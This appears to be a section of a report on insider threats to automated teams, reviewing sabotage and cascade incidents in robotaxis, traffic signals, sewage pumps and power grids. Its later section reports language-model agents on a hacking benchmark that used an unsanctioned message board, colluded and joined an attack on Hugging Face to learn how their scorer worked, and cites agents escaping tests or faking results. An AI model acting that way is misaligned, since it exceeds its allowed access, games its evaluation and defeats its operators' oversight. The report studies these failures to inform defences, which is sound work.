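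A second stall, in the Chinese city of Wuhan at the end of March 2026, had a cause inside the system. Police received the first reports at about 9 p.m. and later attributed the stall to a "system malfunction", without elaborating. More than 100 Baidu taxis stopped, some in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Nobody was hurt. One passenger saw an on-screen message that help would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came, and the passenger eventually got out alone.

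Independent faults could not plausibly explain this. If a city has 500 automated taxis and each has a 1% chance of breaking down on a given evening, about five will break down. The chance that 100 or more break down independently is less than one in $10^{80}$. The taxis must have shared a cause, though the police statement does not establish whether it was in their software, their communications or a central server.

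Neither stall involved an insider, because no taxi misled or obstructed the others on purpose. An attacker who gained access to whatever the Wuhan taxis had in common might deliberately cause the same stall at rush hour. Both events also show that stopping, the simplest safeguard for a moving machine, has limits. A taxi that stops in the middle lane of a fast road, rather than at the kerb, may endanger its passengers.

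### The Los Angeles traffic engineers

The clearest records of insider sabotage involve people and conventional automation. On 21 August 2006, shortly before a planned union protest, two engineers at Los Angeles's traffic control centre interfered with the signals at four busy junctions. The centre's computers controlled 3,200 of the city's 4,300 signals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Charges in alleged traffic sabotage* (2007).

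Prosecutors alleged that the engineers, Gabriel Murillo and Kartik Patel, used a supervisor's login details without permission. According to The Register (2007), they also alleged that Murillo changed the access codes so that only he and Patel could alter the signals. Both men pleaded guilty in 2008 to illegally accessing a city computer. Olivarez-Giles (2008) reported in *Traffic engineers admit hacking* that the signals took four days to become fully operational and that no accidents occurred while they were down.

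Accounts differ on what happened to the lights. Olivarez-Giles, relying on the district attorney's office, wrote that the engineers admitted disconnecting four signal control boxes. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet (2009) instead described several days of very long red lights on the most congested approaches. The second version is much closer to the queue example, in which the insider gave a busy road too little green time. Drivers and engineers may attribute a long red light to bad timing or heavy traffic. The interlocks that The Register (2015) described in Australian signals prevent conflicting greens, but they would not prevent long red lights.

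The four signals were only one in 800 of those the centre controlled, but the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, described substantial backups and delays. The engineers knew which junctions mattered most. Averaging the harm done by randomly chosen insiders would understate the harm that insiders with this knowledge can do.

Replacing the settings at four junctions took four days, longer than it should have. Prosecutors said the changed codes had stopped managers from reprogramming the lights. A city that plans to put a suspicious signal on a fixed timetable therefore needs a method that neither the signal's controller nor anyone who has taken it over can block.

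The Los Angeles case shows that sabotage by an insider can cause days of disruption even when the surrounding equipment works normally. Because the signals followed programmed timings, the case provides no evidence of how neighbouring signals with learned policies would have reacted.

### The pumping station that did not exist

An attack on the sewerage system of Maroochy Shire, on Australia's east coast, comes closer to an insider among machines. In 2000 the system had 142 pumping stations, each with a small computer that started and stopped the pumps, sent alarms and exchanged radio messages with the other stations and a central computer. Abrams and Weiss reconstructed the attack from court documents and other public records in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*.

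Vitek Boden had supervised the system's installation for a contractor, Hunter Watertech, and resigned in December 1999. The council turned him down for a job the following month. He then drove around the district with a laptop, a two-way radio and a stolen station computer, sending commands to the real stations. Boden no longer had any authority over the system, but the network accepted his equipment as one of its own members, which made this false station the insider in this report's terms.

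Pumps failed to run, alarms did not reach the central computer and stations lost contact, all of which looked like early problems with a new installation. The council brought Hunter Watertech back to reinstall and check the system, but this did not help. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) notes that the system at first kept no log of its messages, so the engineers could see little of what was happening.

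A Hunter Watertech employee, Mr Yager, began recording the radio traffic and traced the damaging messages to pumping station 14. When he inspected the station, it was working properly. He suspected that another device was using its number, so he changed the real station's number to 3, which meant that any further message from "station 14" had to be false. On 16 March he communicated with the false station and briefly blocked it, but the intruder shut Yager's computer out of the network for a time and switched to another number.

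That change of number let Yager separate the false member's messages from the real one's, which a shared reward could never have done, but it worked only until the intruder noticed. Signed messages would have been a stronger defence against an impostor who merely copied a station's number. They might not have stopped Boden straight away, since a stolen station computer could have held a valid key until someone revoked it.

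The intrusions continued, and the central computer could no longer control the stations properly, so technicians had to operate pumps by hand. On 26 March untreated sewage overflowed, polluted more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area and ran into a tidal canal. Abrams and Weiss put the spill at 800,000 litres, or about 211,000 US gallons, while GAO gives 264,000 gallons. The council spent A$176,000 on the incident, and Hunter Watertech reportedly spent more than A$500,000.

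Police caught Boden on 23 April, less than an hour after the last intrusion they had recorded that evening. The faults did not return to their normal level until October, more than five months later. Idaho National Laboratory attributes the delay to problems that built up during the attack. The case illustrates the difference between robustness and resilience in a real system, because removing the insider ended the attack but left its effects in the altered settings of the honest stations.

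The trial also showed how hard it can be to trace a message to its sender. Boden argued that malfunctions or council employees could have produced some of the messages. Experts attributed some similar messages to maintenance staff trying to repair the damage, so an honest repair could leave traces much like those of an attack. An appeal court later set aside six of his convictions for using a restricted computer, according to Queensland Judgments, a database of court decisions. The remaining convictions and the two-year prison sentence stood.

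### Faults that spread without an attacker

GAO's 2007 review of control systems also lists accidents in which one fault disabled equipment that was otherwise sound. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in August 2006, two circulation pumps failed and the operators had to shut down a reactor manually. Investigators traced the failure to excessive traffic on the control network, which may have come from another device that had malfunctioned.

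In the August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada, an alarm system at an Ohio utility failed, so its operators did not see important changes on the grid. Several transmission lines then touched trees and disconnected. In the cascade that followed, 508 generating units at 265 power plants shut down.

Disconnecting protects each generator, but when many disconnect together, the rest of the grid is overloaded. The generators here followed fixed rules and no insider was involved, so members' sensible responses can also cause harm in teams that don't use learned policies. With fixed rules, though, engineers can read in advance how each member will respond.

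### Agents that joined an attack

In July 2026, hundreds of learned agents acted together against their operator's intentions. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of language-model agents to test them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found and used an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

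These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. About 95% of the attackers were instances of an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they looked for other ways to get a passing score. The attackers seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

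The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, though some had to be persuaded. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the board's research and because they were inclined to help their peers.

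This differs from one insider in an honest team because the honest members were in the minority. Of the 533 agents that had spent at least four hours on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and refused to take part. That agent was loyal from OpenAI's point of view, but it deviated from the group's goal.

Defences that rely on comparing members would fail in such a group. Under the robot swarm's rule for expelling suspects, about 480 of the 533 agents could have voted out every agent that refused. The two-thirds rule of the Byzantine generals also gives no protection when fewer than a tenth of the members are loyal. Only a check from outside the group, such as a monitor that the agents cannot influence or a firm block on their network access, could have helped.

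Each agent also had its own task and score, and OpenAI did not want them to cooperate, so they were not a cooperative team in the MARL sense. One researcher noted, however, that the agents had learned in training to work with others in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments so readily. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this.

In Zarov and colleagues' simulated version of the incident, by contrast, none of the agents under pressure joined in. The models and incentives were different. The agents in the July incident expected the attack to help them pass their own tests. A scenario in which a few members press the others to misbehave may therefore miss the more dangerous case, in which most members have the same reason to misbehave.

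The investigators' counts of agents and messages rest on fairly complete records, but their accounts of the agents' motives are less certain. Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The accounts of motives depend more than the counts do on which passages those agents selected. The investigators caught errors in the agents' analysis and expect that others remain. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact material from their report.

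The incident also does not show how well anyone could have contained the agents. Many of the runs ended together early on 12 July for reasons the investigators do not know, and Hugging Face did not cut off access until 13 July.

### What the missing cases can tell

No publicly documented incident involves an insider in a deployed MARL team. The Los Angeles and Maroochy cases involved insiders but no learned agents. The taxis ran learned software, but no insider was involved. The July agents acted together against their operator.

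The simplest explanation is that few such teams are in service. Incidents may also have happened without becoming public. In 2007 GAO found that the United States had no authoritative central process for collecting and analysing information on control-system incidents. Experts told GAO that companies kept quiet for fear of legal liability and damage to their reputation, and several believed that incidents were going unreported. Reporting rules have changed since then, so these findings are better evidence of companies' incentives to stay quiet than of current practice.

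METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results, according to the technology news site The Decoder. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

An operator may also fail to recognise an insider. The Maroochy engineers spent weeks looking for installation faults while a saboteur was active. If a learned traffic signal misbehaved, a city would probably switch it to a timetable, replace the controller and record an equipment fault. The city would not need to find out whether neighbouring signals had made the jam worse, which is what a researcher would most want to know.

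A short calculation shows how little the absence of cases proves. Let $p$ be the chance that a deployed team has a serious insider incident in a year, and $r$ the chance that such an incident is recognised and made public. If outsiders have observed $N$ team-years, such as ten teams for two years each, the chance of no public case is

$$(1-rp)^N.$$

If deployed MARL teams had run for a total of 20 team-years and every incident became public, an incident rate of 14% per team per year would still leave a 5% chance of no public case. If only one incident in five became public, the rate could be 70% with the same chance. These numbers are illustrations. Nobody has published a count of deployed MARL teams or of the years they have run, so the lack of recorded cases cannot support even a rough estimate of the risk.
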